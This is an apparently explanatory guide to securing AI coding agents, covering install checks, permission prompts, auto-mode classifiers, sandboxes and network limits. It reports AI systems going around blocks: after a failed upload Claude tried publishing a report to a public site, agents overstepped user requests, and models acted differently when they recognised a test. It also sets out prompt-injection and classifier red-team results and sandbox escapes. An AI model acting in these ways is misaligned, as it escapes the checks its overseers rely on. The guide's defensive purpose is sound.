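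The best place to run an unknown repository is a virtual machine or container that holds no keys and that the user deletes afterwards. NVIDIA considers a separate virtual machine with limited network access safer than a container. The 0DIN attack would still have worked in either, but the attacker would have got a shell on a machine with no keys to steal. Such an environment takes time to set up, and any part of the project that needs real credentials won't run in it. It also wouldn't have helped the JetBrains users, who gave the plug-ins their keys voluntarily. The main protection in that case is to install fewer plug-ins and be cautious about giving them keys.

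### Testing the settings without real malware

Hsu's *Postmortem* describes how, in May 2026, an Nx contributor installed packages in an outside project whose settings required releases to be at least seven days old. The project also pinned pnpm to version 10.14, but pnpm has supported that setting only since 10.16. Version 10.14 ignored it without a warning and installed a malicious package that was 77 minutes old. The malware stole the contributor's GitHub access token and used it within 74 seconds. A week later, an attacker published a malicious version of the Nx editor extension under the contributor's name.

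Only someone who knew pnpm's version history could have found the problem by reading the configuration, but a test would have revealed it. The tests below should run in a disposable copy of the real project, so that they use its pinned package manager. They should also run from the agent's own shell, because it may load different settings from the developer's terminal. They need repeating whenever the package manager changes.

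- **Lockfile:** change a version number in the dependency list, leave the lockfile alone and run npm's strict install command, `npm ci`. It should stop with an error. In pip's hash-checking mode, changing one character of a stored hash should have the same effect.
- **Waiting period:** temporarily set it to ten years and request an exact version of a package the project already trusts. The package manager should refuse. Mansharof lists the errors to expect: pnpm mentions the minimum release age, Yarn says the versions are quarantined, and npm finds no matching version before a certain date. The pnpm and npm messages include the cutoff date, which helps to reveal a mistake in the units. npm may display the setting as "null" even when it is active, so the refusal is better evidence. Testing with a brand-new public release is riskier, because a failed test would install it.
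- **Install scripts:** run `npm approve-scripts --allow-scripts-pending`, which lists the packages whose scripts are waiting for approval. Then write a small package whose install script only creates an empty file, add it as a dependency and check that the file doesn't appear. For pip, request a trusted package that exists only in source form and expect a refusal.
- **Approved registry:** request a well-known package that isn't on the approved list, then try to install it directly from the public registry. Both attempts should fail. On a managed machine, try the same with a harmless editor plug-in.
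- **Throwaway environment:** put a made-up key in a file in the real home folder and another in an environment variable on the host, then ask the agent to look for both from inside the environment. It should find neither. Leave a file inside, delete the environment, create a new one and check that the file has gone.

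## Deciding who approves an agent's commands

Install checks cover only one kind of command. A coding agent also deletes files, changes databases and uploads results, and the harness needs some way of deciding whether each action may go ahead. There are four common arrangements:

| Who decides | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The harness shows a permission prompt before most actions | People stop reading the prompts |
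| A saved allow-rule | Commands that match the rule run without a prompt | Many rules match far too much |
| A classifier | A second model reviews the action and blocks it if it looks dangerous | It misses some dangerous actions |
| Nobody | Every command runs at once | Only limits outside the harness can stop a bad command |

An owner can combine these four arrangements. Claude Code, for example, applies the user's saved rules first and sends most of the remaining commands to a classifier. All four arrangements control only whether a command starts, while operating-system limits determine what it can reach once it is running.

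### Why people stop reading the prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex approves around 99% of requests, even though a model doesn't get bored. It is more telling that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A plan usually comes up once per task, whereas a developer may face dozens or hundreds of command prompts a day.

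Anthropic also tested people's attention directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester answered. The testers stopped the command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with session length.

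This decline is usually called approval fatigue, but some of it may have occurred because the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones working fastest and reading least. None of the testers had their own code or data at stake, so developers on their own projects may be more careful. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more alert than usual. Anthropic commissioned the study and had an interest in the result. To match the classifier, developers would still have to be more than six times as likely as these testers to notice a dangerous command.

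The study also suggests that a tired person adds little as a second check. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode would have allowed. Requiring approval from both a tester and auto mode would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who sees only a few prompts a day might do better, but even the early-session rate was only 17%.

### Allow-rules and switching review off

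People who are tired of prompts often save rules that let commands run without approval. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one such rule for the shell by June 2026. It reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do whatever the user can. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that is far too broad. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI also allowed every command beginning with "python".

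A sensible allow-rule covers one specific job, such as running a project's tests. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of its Codex documentation, recommends such narrow rules and suggests adjusting the sandbox when too many routine actions need approval. But even a narrow rule lets a command run without anyone checking the code it starts. Liu and colleagues also document ways that attackers have bypassed approval dialogs and allowlists in several products. Allow-rules therefore save time but offer little protection against an adversary.

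Claude Code also has deny-rules, which block matching commands in every mode, and ask-rules, which force a permission prompt even in auto mode. A written instruction to the agent, such as "never touch the production database", is much weaker because, as Anthropic explains, the harness enforces permission rules, while instructions only influence what the model tries to do. In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested carefully written security instructions on six models and found that they reduced the success rate of harmful execution requests from 67.4% to 43.6%.

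A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic says to use that mode only in an isolated environment, such as a container or virtual machine without internet access, because it gives no protection against prompt injection or mistakes. The much stricter "don't ask" mode also depends on allow-rules, but the harness refuses any action the rules don't cover instead of prompting the user for approval.

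### How auto mode reaches a decision

Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code's terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan unless a setting says otherwise. For each action, the harness goes through these steps and stops at the first that applies:

1. It checks the user's deny-, ask- and allow-rules. While auto mode is on, it ignores allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary code. Narrow ones still work, though the setting `autoMode.classifyAllShell` suspends those for shell commands as well.
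2. It approves read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder. Certain protected files are an exception, including Claude Code's own settings and those of npm and Yarn.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.

If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for another way to do the job. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do.

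Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the tools' output. Claude's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decisions, and text on a hostile web page can't reach it directly. But the classifier also doesn't receive the contents of a file that Claude has just downloaded. By contrast, the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex receives relevant tool output and can look up missing facts. This gives it more information, but may also expose it to hostile text. When Anthropic tried including Claude's messages and the tool output, its classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

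The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no check, then reasons at more length about any action it flagged. In Anthropic's early tests, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. That 17% is only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. These tests ran the classifier on Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5, which may do better.

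Anthropic instructs the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an unauthorised outside destination. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the user can't override such a "hard" block by asking in the chat, and has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Most other blocks are "soft", including those on production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and running code straight from a download. The user can override a soft block by naming the exact action, so asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise overwriting its shared history.

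Even a hard block depends on the classifier recognising the action, and in early tests the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. An owner who needs certainty about a particular command should use a deny-rule or, better, remove the access that makes the command dangerous. A custom list of hard blocks replaces the built-in one unless it includes the entry `"$defaults"`, so an administrator who adds one rule can accidentally remove the protection against data theft. The command `claude auto-mode config` shows which rules are in force.

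The harness has a separate check for commands that delete the user's home folder or the root of the disk. When it recognises one, it prompts the user for approval in the terminal and blocks the command if nobody answers within two minutes.

By default, auto mode lets Claude install any dependency that the project lists. It also lets Claude read keys from a project's settings file and send them to the service they belong to. NVIDIA's malicious pull request added its package to the project's dependency list. So auto mode doesn't replace the install checks or keep keys away from the agent.

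The scan of incoming content described earlier adds a warning to suspicious text before Claude reads it, but doesn't remove the text. Planted instructions succeed only if Claude follows them despite any warning and a classifier that never received them approves the resulting action.

After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode shows the user permission prompts again until they approve an action. In an unattended run, nobody can answer a prompt, so the blocked action doesn't run and Claude keeps working, though the harness originally ended the run at that point. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten among the last fifty reviews. Neither system asks the user about an action that the reviewer has mistakenly approved.

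### Attacks on the classifier

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones the classifier would allow. Anthropic then hardened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The improvement seems to extend beyond the examples Anthropic had seen. These attacks were much more malicious than ordinary work, so 7% is not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in daily use.

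Trajectory Labs, another outside company, ran the injection test described earlier, trying each of 72 scenarios ten times. It tested the model and the harness together, using the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% for each model |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
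| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

Anthropic commissioned this work, and Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks to the older Opus 4.7. The attacks were new to all the tested models, but attacks written for one company's model may not be the most effective against another's. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test, so the Codex figures may be out of date. Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions.

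The second row of the table matters most for judging auto mode. Claude resisted almost all of these attacks without a reviewer, so the classifier had almost nothing left to catch, and the zero is mostly due to the models. In Codex, by contrast, Auto-review stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that succeeded without it. Auto mode may have contributed more in the browser tests of Opus 5 mentioned earlier, since The Decoder reports that the zero rate across 129 scenarios held only with auto mode on.

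Models may also be more careful when they suspect a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the November system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the model's behavioural audits, investigators linked its internal recognition of a test to a specific choice it made, compared with 32% for Opus 5. These audits weren't prompt-injection tests, and cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the recognition changes behaviour. The results are still a reason to be cautious about a perfect score that depends mainly on the model.

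Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. The model marked 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions as involving serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the tester study because users chose their own mode and may have given different kinds of work to each.

### Independent tests

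In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, outside researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests with a clear goal but an unclear scope. They found a miss rate well above the 17% that Anthropic had reported. A major reason was that the classifier doesn't review edits inside the project folder.

In October, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on two sets of tasks. The first had 682 ordinary development requests that could easily lead to harm, such as a leaked credential or deleted data. Harm occurred in 14.8% of them under auto mode and 19.7% without review. The second had 102 tasks in which the harm was inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these under auto mode and 71.6% without review.

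Wu, Chen and colleagues used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, and their runs without review used a different harness, so these numbers don't describe the product that Anthropic ships. The results do show a weakness in the design. In one task, the user asked for a database migration, and the project's migration command also deleted three tables. The classifier had no basis for blocking the command because it was exactly what the user had requested.

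The researchers' own system, Caper, first runs each command in a sandbox without network access. It records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and where it tried to connect, and a reviewing model uses this record to decide whether to approve the command. If the model rejects it, Caper restores the sandbox to its earlier state. Replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper, while keeping the same models, reduced the harm rate from 62.7% to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden harm and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the others. Caper wrongly blocked 2.0% of matching harmless tasks. A hostile program could still run harmlessly during the trial and do its damage later, and neither set of tasks included an attacker who tried this.

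### How zero in 720 fits with 60 to 80%

The August attack on auto mode succeeded in 60 to 80% of runs, though there were only a few. This is compatible with auto mode's perfect score in the Trajectory Labs test, because that test used a fixed set of attacks and Rehberger designed his for this product. If the set had included his attack as a 73rd scenario and it had succeeded in seven of ten runs, the overall attack success rate would have been 7 in 730, or about 1%. That would still look excellent, but an attacker who knew which scenario worked could keep using it.

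The 720 attempts are also weaker evidence than 720 independent attempts would be, because ten runs of the same scenario are likely to turn out alike. If all the attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But if each scenario either always works or never does, there are only 72 observations, and the upper limit rises to about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks similar to the ones tested, so they don't cover Rehberger's, which contained no planted instructions.

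### What an 11% miss rate means over several commands

After the tester study came out, Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. Suppose that planted text has taken over the agent on Mara's laptop, and the agent tries five dangerous commands during the night, mixed in with ordinary work. If the classifier misses each with probability 0.11 and the misses are independent, it catches all five with probability 0.89^5, or about 56%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore:

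1 − 0.89^5 ≈ 0.44, or 44%

If the five commands came one after another, auto mode would pause after blocking three in a row. The chance that at least one of the first three would get through is 1 − 0.89^3, or about 30%. After a pause, a person would have to answer the prompts, and the testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

The five judgements are probably not independent, however, because the same classifier makes them all. If it misjudges one command, it will probably misjudge similar ones. In the tester study, people stopped about 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed, which suggests that some commands are harder for any reviewer to catch.

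Repeated attacks on models show similar clustering. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time, and that at least one of a hundred succeeded 63% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 99%. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Opus 4.6 in a desktop test without safeguards, where the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With 200 independent attempts, success would have been practically certain.

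If each command has an 11% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one of five gets through is between 11% and 55%, however the misses are related. It is 11% if the classifier always misses either all five or none, and 55% if it never misses more than one. An attacker who has studied the classifier can choose commands it tends to miss, which raises the chance for each command above 11%.

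### Supervised, unattended and production work

For everyday work with a developer at the keyboard, auto mode is probably a better default than prompting for every command. The developer's attention is better spent reading Claude's plan at the start and the finished changes at the end. A few ask-rules can force a prompt for actions that are hard to undo, provided the prompts are rare enough that people still read them. Manual approval suits sensitive tasks that take only a handful of commands. Codex's Auto-review has a similar role to auto mode, but it reviews only actions that need approval, mostly requests to leave the sandbox, so the sandbox settings matter just as much.

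Unattended work needs a setup that is safe when nobody answers approval prompts. For a predictable job, such as running tests on every code change, the best choice is a short list of narrow allow-rules with everything else refused. Claude Code's non-interactive runs have done this by default since version 2.1.302. A short list is too restrictive for a long, open-ended task, so auto mode on an isolated machine that holds no valuable keys is more practical. Running with no review makes sense only on a machine that can't reach anything important and whose contents the owner is willing to lose. In response to the August results, Willison concentrated on keeping agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

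In production, where a mistake affects customers or live data, a person should approve each change, as Anthropic still recommends. But asking someone to click to approve each of the agent's commands would bring back the problem that the tester study found. It is safer for the agent to prepare the change without production credentials, and for a second person to read the whole change and apply it from outside the agent's session.

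## Confining the agent with a sandbox and network limits

Rules and reviewers determine whether a command may start, while a sandbox limits what the command can do once it is running. The sandbox can therefore still protect the machine if planted text leads the model to issue a harmful command and the classifier approves it.

To open a file or a network connection, a program has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks the request and either carries it out or returns an error. A sandbox adds rules to that check, and they also apply to every program the sandboxed command starts. Devin could lift the block on its download because its account had the right to do so, but nothing inside a sandbox is supposed to be able to lift the sandbox's rules, whatever the agent intends.

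A sandbox helps with commands that look harmless. Anthropic writes that the boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". In the 0DIN demonstration, a sandbox that blocked the outside source would have stopped the script from fetching its hostile instructions, even though the set-up command looked reasonable to Claude.

### From a command sandbox to a separate machine

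| Option | What it isolates | What it shares with the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox around each command | Shell commands and the programs they start | The kernel; the harness itself stays outside | Little delay, but some tools fail |
| Operating-system sandbox around the whole agent | The harness, its file tools and its plug-ins as well | The kernel | More rules to write, because the harness needs its own folders and addresses |
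| Container | The whole agent, with its own set of system files | The kernel and any mounted folders | Someone has to build and update the container's contents |
| Virtual machine | The whole agent, with its own kernel | The physical hardware and any shared folders | More memory, a slower start and a second set of tools |
| Separate remote machine | Everything on the developer's own computer | Only the code, accounts and keys the owner gives it | Network delay, and another company may hold the code |

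With the first option, Claude Code's built-in file and web tools run outside the sandbox, as do hooks (commands the harness runs automatically) and local servers that supply extra tools. Anthropic therefore considers this option insufficient for fully unattended work. Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, still in beta, puts the whole Claude Code process behind the same kind of boundary.

A container is stronger in one way, because the agent sees only the files someone has put there. But it still uses the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw may let hostile code escape. On Linux, Gemini CLI can reduce this risk with gVisor, which handles the container's system calls in a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program. A virtual machine has its own complete kernel. Docker offers a microVM, a small virtual machine with a private copy of Docker's container software, so the agent can run containers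 without controlling the host's.

Docker also promises "no path back to the host", which is too strong if the project folder is shared. An agent that has been tricked can change the project's code, and if Mara later runs that code in her normal terminal, it will have all her permissions. She needs to review the changes before running the code, whichever option she uses.

A remote machine keeps hostile code off the laptop, but as the Devin test showed, it doesn't protect secrets stored on the remote machine. Codex's cloud version reduces that risk by splitting each job into two phases. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the setup phase can use the network and the owner's configured secrets to install dependencies. OpenAI then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the owner has enabled internet access. A malicious install script could still run during setup,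 when the secrets and the network are both available, so the install checks are still necessary.

A command sandbox with tight file and network limits is probably enough for everyday supervised work. For unattended work, the whole agent should run inside a sandbox, and code from a stranger should still run in a disposable virtual machine.

### File limits and egress control

Sandboxes have separate rules for writing and reading files. Most products restrict writing to the project and a temporary folder. They also block changes to certain files inside the project, such as the harness's settings, the editor's settings and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. If a sandboxed command could edit those files, it could add instructions that another program would later run outside the sandbox.

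Sandboxes usually restrict reads much less than writes. Compilers and libraries are scattered around the disk, so blocking reads breaks more tools. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read nearly the whole computer by default, including files that hold credentials.

On Linux, Claude Code runs each sandboxed command in a separate network with no outside connection except through a proxy. The proxy is a program outside the sandbox that checks the name of each requested site against a list and passes on permitted connections. It also refuses names that lead back to the machine itself, or to the address where a cloud machine can obtain credentials, unless the user has allowed those addresses.

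File limits and network limits each give little protection alone. If Mara restricts only file access, hostile code can still send out anything it can read, including her source code and her API key, which file limits don't protect because it is in an environment variable. If she restricts only the network, the code can add commands to a file that her terminal runs at startup. The next time she opens a terminal, those commands run outside the sandbox with full network access.

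### A configuration for a web project

Suppose Mara is building an online shop in `~/code/shop` on a Linux laptop. Claude has to edit the code, install packages from npm and call a test server. It has no reason to read her other files or the shop's `.env` file, which holds real passwords. Her Claude Code settings could look like this:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories": true,
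    "deny": ["Read(//home/mara/code/shop/.env)"]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org", "staging.shop.example"]
    }
  }
}
```

The configuration doesn't need a list of writable folders because the sandbox already limits writing to the project and a temporary folder. Mara sets the read limits with permission rules because Claude Code applies these rules to both its file tools and sandboxed commands. A `denyRead` entry in the sandbox settings wouldn't stop the file-reading tool.

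By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes it exit instead. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false stops Claude from retrying a failed command outside the sandbox. Otherwise, a saved allow-rule that matches the command also approves the retry, so a rule Mara wrote to save time could let the command run outside the sandbox without a prompt.

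By default, Claude in auto mode can request addresses outside the allowed list for a single command, and the classifier decides whether to allow them. The `strictAllowlist` setting limits commands to the listed addresses. It doesn't affect Claude's web-reading tool, which follows its own permission rules, but a saved rule that lets the tool read a site also lets shell commands access that site.

Some things will break on the first day:

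| What fails | Why | A narrow repair |
|---|---|---|
| A package can't download a browser or database component | The component is on a site that isn't listed | Add the one address named in the error |
| The shop can't load its settings when Claude starts it | The `.env` file is unreadable | Give the tests a separate file with made-up values |
| Tests can't reach a server Mara started in her own terminal | On Linux, each sandboxed command has its own private local network | Start the server and run the tests in one command |
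| A database program can't connect, even to an allowed address | It ignores the proxy | Mara runs that step herself |
| The test runner Jest hangs | Its file-watching helper doesn't work in the sandbox | Run `jest --no-watchman` |
| Docker commands fail | Docker is incompatible with the sandbox | Start the containers by hand, or move the agent to a virtual machine |

A tool installed in Mara's home folder may also fail because it can't read its own files. Installing it for the whole system should fix that.

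For the Docker problem, Claude Code can exempt chosen commands from the sandbox, and the documentation gives `docker compose` as an example. But that command takes its instructions from a project file that Claude can edit, so an exemption would let Claude write the instructions and then run them with Mara's full access. Anthropic warns about this risk, and it doesn't seem worth taking to save one manual command.

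The other products accept similar configurations. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* makes the project writable, hides its `.env` files and allows a few domains. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* has a longer example for a full web project, which allows package registries, container registries and all of Google's API addresses. Cursor says the project also needs a database on the local network, but the list contains no private address. Cursor blocks private addresses by default, so the agent probably couldn't reach the database, which shows why even official examples need testing.

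University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* recommends starting with a small allowlist and storing each project's additions in its repository as the project grows, so that a colleague sees every new address in review. This works well for a team's own code, but an unfamiliar repository may come with settings that loosen the sandbox. If Mara passes her settings, including the ban on retries outside the sandbox, to Claude Code with the `--settings` flag, version 2.1.285 and later ignore repository settings that would loosen the sandbox.

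### What the four products confine by default

According to their official documentation, the four agents start with very different sandbox and network settings. The entries below are based on documentation from 2026: October and November for Claude Code and Cursor, August for Gemini CLI, and June and July for Codex. They draw on OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Cursor's *Run Modes*, Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* and the pages already named.

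| Product | Sandbox at first start | Files | Network | What the user should switch on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off | Once on, commands write to the project and a temporary folder and read almost everything | Once on, no addresses until the user or classifier approves them | The sandbox, the read block, and the two settings that prevent running without it |
| Codex | On | Commands write to the project and temporary folders, but not to Git's own data | Off | Rules that hide secret files; an address list before enabling the network |
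| Cursor | On for most shell commands in the recommended mode | Commands write to the project and temporary folders and can read the whole system | Nearly 100 built-in domains, plus the user's own | "Workspace" read access and the "sandbox.json Only" network mode |
| Gemini CLI | Off | With the default macOS profile, commands write to the project and can read most files | Open with that profile | The sandbox, then a profile that also restricts reading and sends traffic through a proxy |

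Codex has the safest defaults of the four. Its main risk is that if a user turns on network access for commands without also enabling the `network_proxy` feature, commands can connect anywhere. Codex also has a sandbox for native Windows. Claude Code doesn't, so its Windows users need a Linux environment (WSL2), a container or a virtual machine to confine the agent.

Cursor's default network mode allows access to a built-in set of domains, including github.com, gitlab.com and google.com, although the documentation describes network access as blocked. Cursor added the "Workspace" read setting in version 3.23, on 1 October 2026, so people who configured Cursor earlier may not know about it.

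Gemini CLI asks before running tools, according to Google's *Gemini CLI settings*. It also has a separate sandbox for individual tools. Google explains how to disable this sandbox but doesn't say whether it is on by default, so users should check `security.toolSandboxing` themselves.

Many individual users can no longer use Gemini CLI. Google's *An important update* announced that Gemini CLI would stop serving free users and Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers on 18 June 2026, and directed them to Antigravity CLI. Business customers and people with paid API keys keep access, according to Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026). Anyone who switched should check the sandbox settings again, because the old ones may not carry over.

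### How a sandbox fails in practice

Developers often give the sandbox access to more files than the agent needs. Mounting the whole home folder, for example, exposes the login keys, cloud credentials and startup files that the sandbox was supposed to protect. The project folder alone is usually enough. Extra folders can be mounted read-only, which is Gemini CLI's default for folders the user adds to its sandbox.

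Access to the host's Docker control socket is just as dangerous, because a program with that access can start new containers that can reach the host's files. Anthropic warns that exposing the socket "effectively grants access to the host system". Google's instructions for running Gemini CLI inside a container while keeping its sandbox require mounting the socket. It is better to use a single outer container or virtual machine and not mount the socket.

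Broad network exceptions are harder to avoid. A developer who allows github.com so that the agent can fetch code also makes it possible to send data to an attacker's account there, because anyone can open an account and the allowlist filters only by site. Claude Code's proxy also relies on the site name that the program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so hostile code may be able to reach sites outside the list, as Anthropic acknowledges. A company that needs more certainty can run its own proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

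OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a compromise the company uses internally, which allows expected destinations, blocks known unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Requiring approval helps with unfamiliar domains but doesn't stop data from leaving through approved ones. The most effective precaution is still to keep valuable data out of the sandbox.

People also turn the limits off to finish a task. The blogger DeepakNess tried the sandbox in Google's Antigravity, which was off by default at the time. After repeated requests to run the same command to repair file ownership, the blogger called it "annoying as hell" and turned it off. A user reported on Google's developer forum, in *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*, that the sandbox had blocked the project's installed packages because Git was set to ignore them.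 One of the user's workarounds was to disable the ignore file between commits.

These are only two complaints, but they show how a sandbox that blocks ordinary work leads people to turn it off, often permanently. An administrator should therefore test a new configuration on a real project and make the narrow fixes it needs before giving it to everyone. Claude Code's managed settings can then prevent developers from turning the sandbox off.

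The sandbox is itself software and can have flaws. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 1* (Lisichkin, 2026) began a Pillar Security series in July 2026 on ways that coding agents had escaped from the sandbox to the host. Installing updates promptly fixes known flaws. Running a command sandbox inside a virtual machine gives some protection against unknown ones, because hostile code would have to get through both.

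### Giving each agent only the authority it needs

A sandbox normally applies one set of limits to a whole session. But some harnesses split a job among several agents, with one running the tests and another editing the code, and these don't need the same rights. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, built a system called CapScope that gives each agent its own permissions:

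1. Before any agent reads the project's files, a model predicts which files and commands the task will need. It receives only the user's request and the names of the files. Ordinary code checks the prediction and freezes it as the upper limit for the whole task.
2. When the main agent hands over part of the job, the new agent gets only the permissions that part requires, within the upper limit.
3. The harness compares every tool call with the permissions of the agent that made it, and refuses the call if they don't cover it.

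Suppose the test output contains a planted instruction to replace a security key in the source code. The agent that runs the tests reads this instruction but can't edit source files, while the agent that can edit them normally never receives the raw test output. A single policy for the whole task couldn't provide this separation, because it has to permit editing for the repair to succeed.

The researchers tried four arrangements on five small Python repairs, with the planted text in five different places and three runs of each combination.

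| Permissions | Planted action carried out | Repair completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 of 75 runs | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list was almost certain to do poorly because it covered only familiar dangers, and the researchers chose planted actions that could be legitimate in another task, such as writing to a project file. The comparison between 33 and 3 is more informative because it isolates most of the benefit of separate permissions. CapScope didn't make the model any harder to fool. The model still proposed the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the harness usually blocked it.

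All three successful attacks used `AGENTS.md`, an instruction file that the harness loads automatically. They succeeded in 3 of the 15 runs that placed the attacker's text there (20%), compared with 3 of all 75 runs (4%). Text in that file can influence how the main agent describes a subtask, and therefore which permissions it hands over.

CapScope also took more than twice as long as running without limits, partly because the model often repeated a refused request. In two of its seven failed repairs, the initial prediction had left out a permission the work needed. A person could approve that permission in normal use, but the experiment didn't allow such approvals.

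The test used one fairly small model, qwen3.5-flash, so the attack rates don't transfer to the leading commercial agents. It would also be harder to predict which permissions larger jobs need. Mara uses a single agent that both reads and edits, so she would gain little from this division until she split the work.

Separate permissions don't replace the operating-system sandbox. An agent with permission to run tests can still start hostile code, because the test program loads the project's own files. Bouras and colleagues therefore recommend using both.

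### Checking the limits without hostile code

Mara can test her configuration with a dummy file and a harmless web address:

1. In an ordinary terminal, she creates `~/sandbox-dummy.txt` containing the word "test", reads it back and runs `curl https://example.com`. Everything should work, which rules out a mistyped name or a broken connection as the cause of later errors.
2. She asks Claude to run `cat ~/sandbox-dummy.txt`. It should fail. If it prints "test", the read block isn't working, although the sandbox may still be on.
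3. She asks Claude to open the same file with its file-reading tool, which runs outside the command sandbox. Claude Code should block this too.
4. She asks Claude to run `touch ~/sandbox-probe`, which tries to create an empty file in her home folder. It should fail.
5. She asks Claude to run `curl https://example.com`, which should fail, and then `curl https://registry.npmjs.org`, which should work. If the first succeeds in auto mode, the classifier may have approved the extra address because `strictAllowlist` is off.

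Claude has to run the commands in steps 2 to 5 itself, because commands that Mara types at Claude Code's `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox and so don't reliably test it. If Claude offers to retry a failed command without the sandbox, which her settings forbid, she should decline and check why the offer appeared.

On Linux, Codex users can run the `touch` or `curl` command in the sandbox, without involving the model, by putting `codex sandbox linux` before it. Both commands should fail with the default settings. Cursor sets the environment variable `CURSOR_SANDBOX` inside its sandbox on macOS and Linux. The variable confirms that the sandbox is on but doesn't show which files or addresses it blocks, so Cursor users need the file and network tests as well.

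## Keeping API keys out of the agent's reach

Mara's sandbox can hide her `.env` file but not an API key set as an environment variable in her terminal, because every command Claude runs starts with that terminal's variables in memory.

### How a variable reaches hostile code

Suppose Mara sets the key in her terminal in the morning and later asks Claude to install a package.

1. The shell in her terminal holds the key as one of its variables.
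2. She starts Claude Code from that terminal. The new program receives a copy of the shell's variables, including the key.
3. Claude Code starts another shell for the install command, and that shell receives a copy too.
4. The package manager and the package's install script each receive a copy. If the script is hostile, it can read the key without opening a file or asking for permission.

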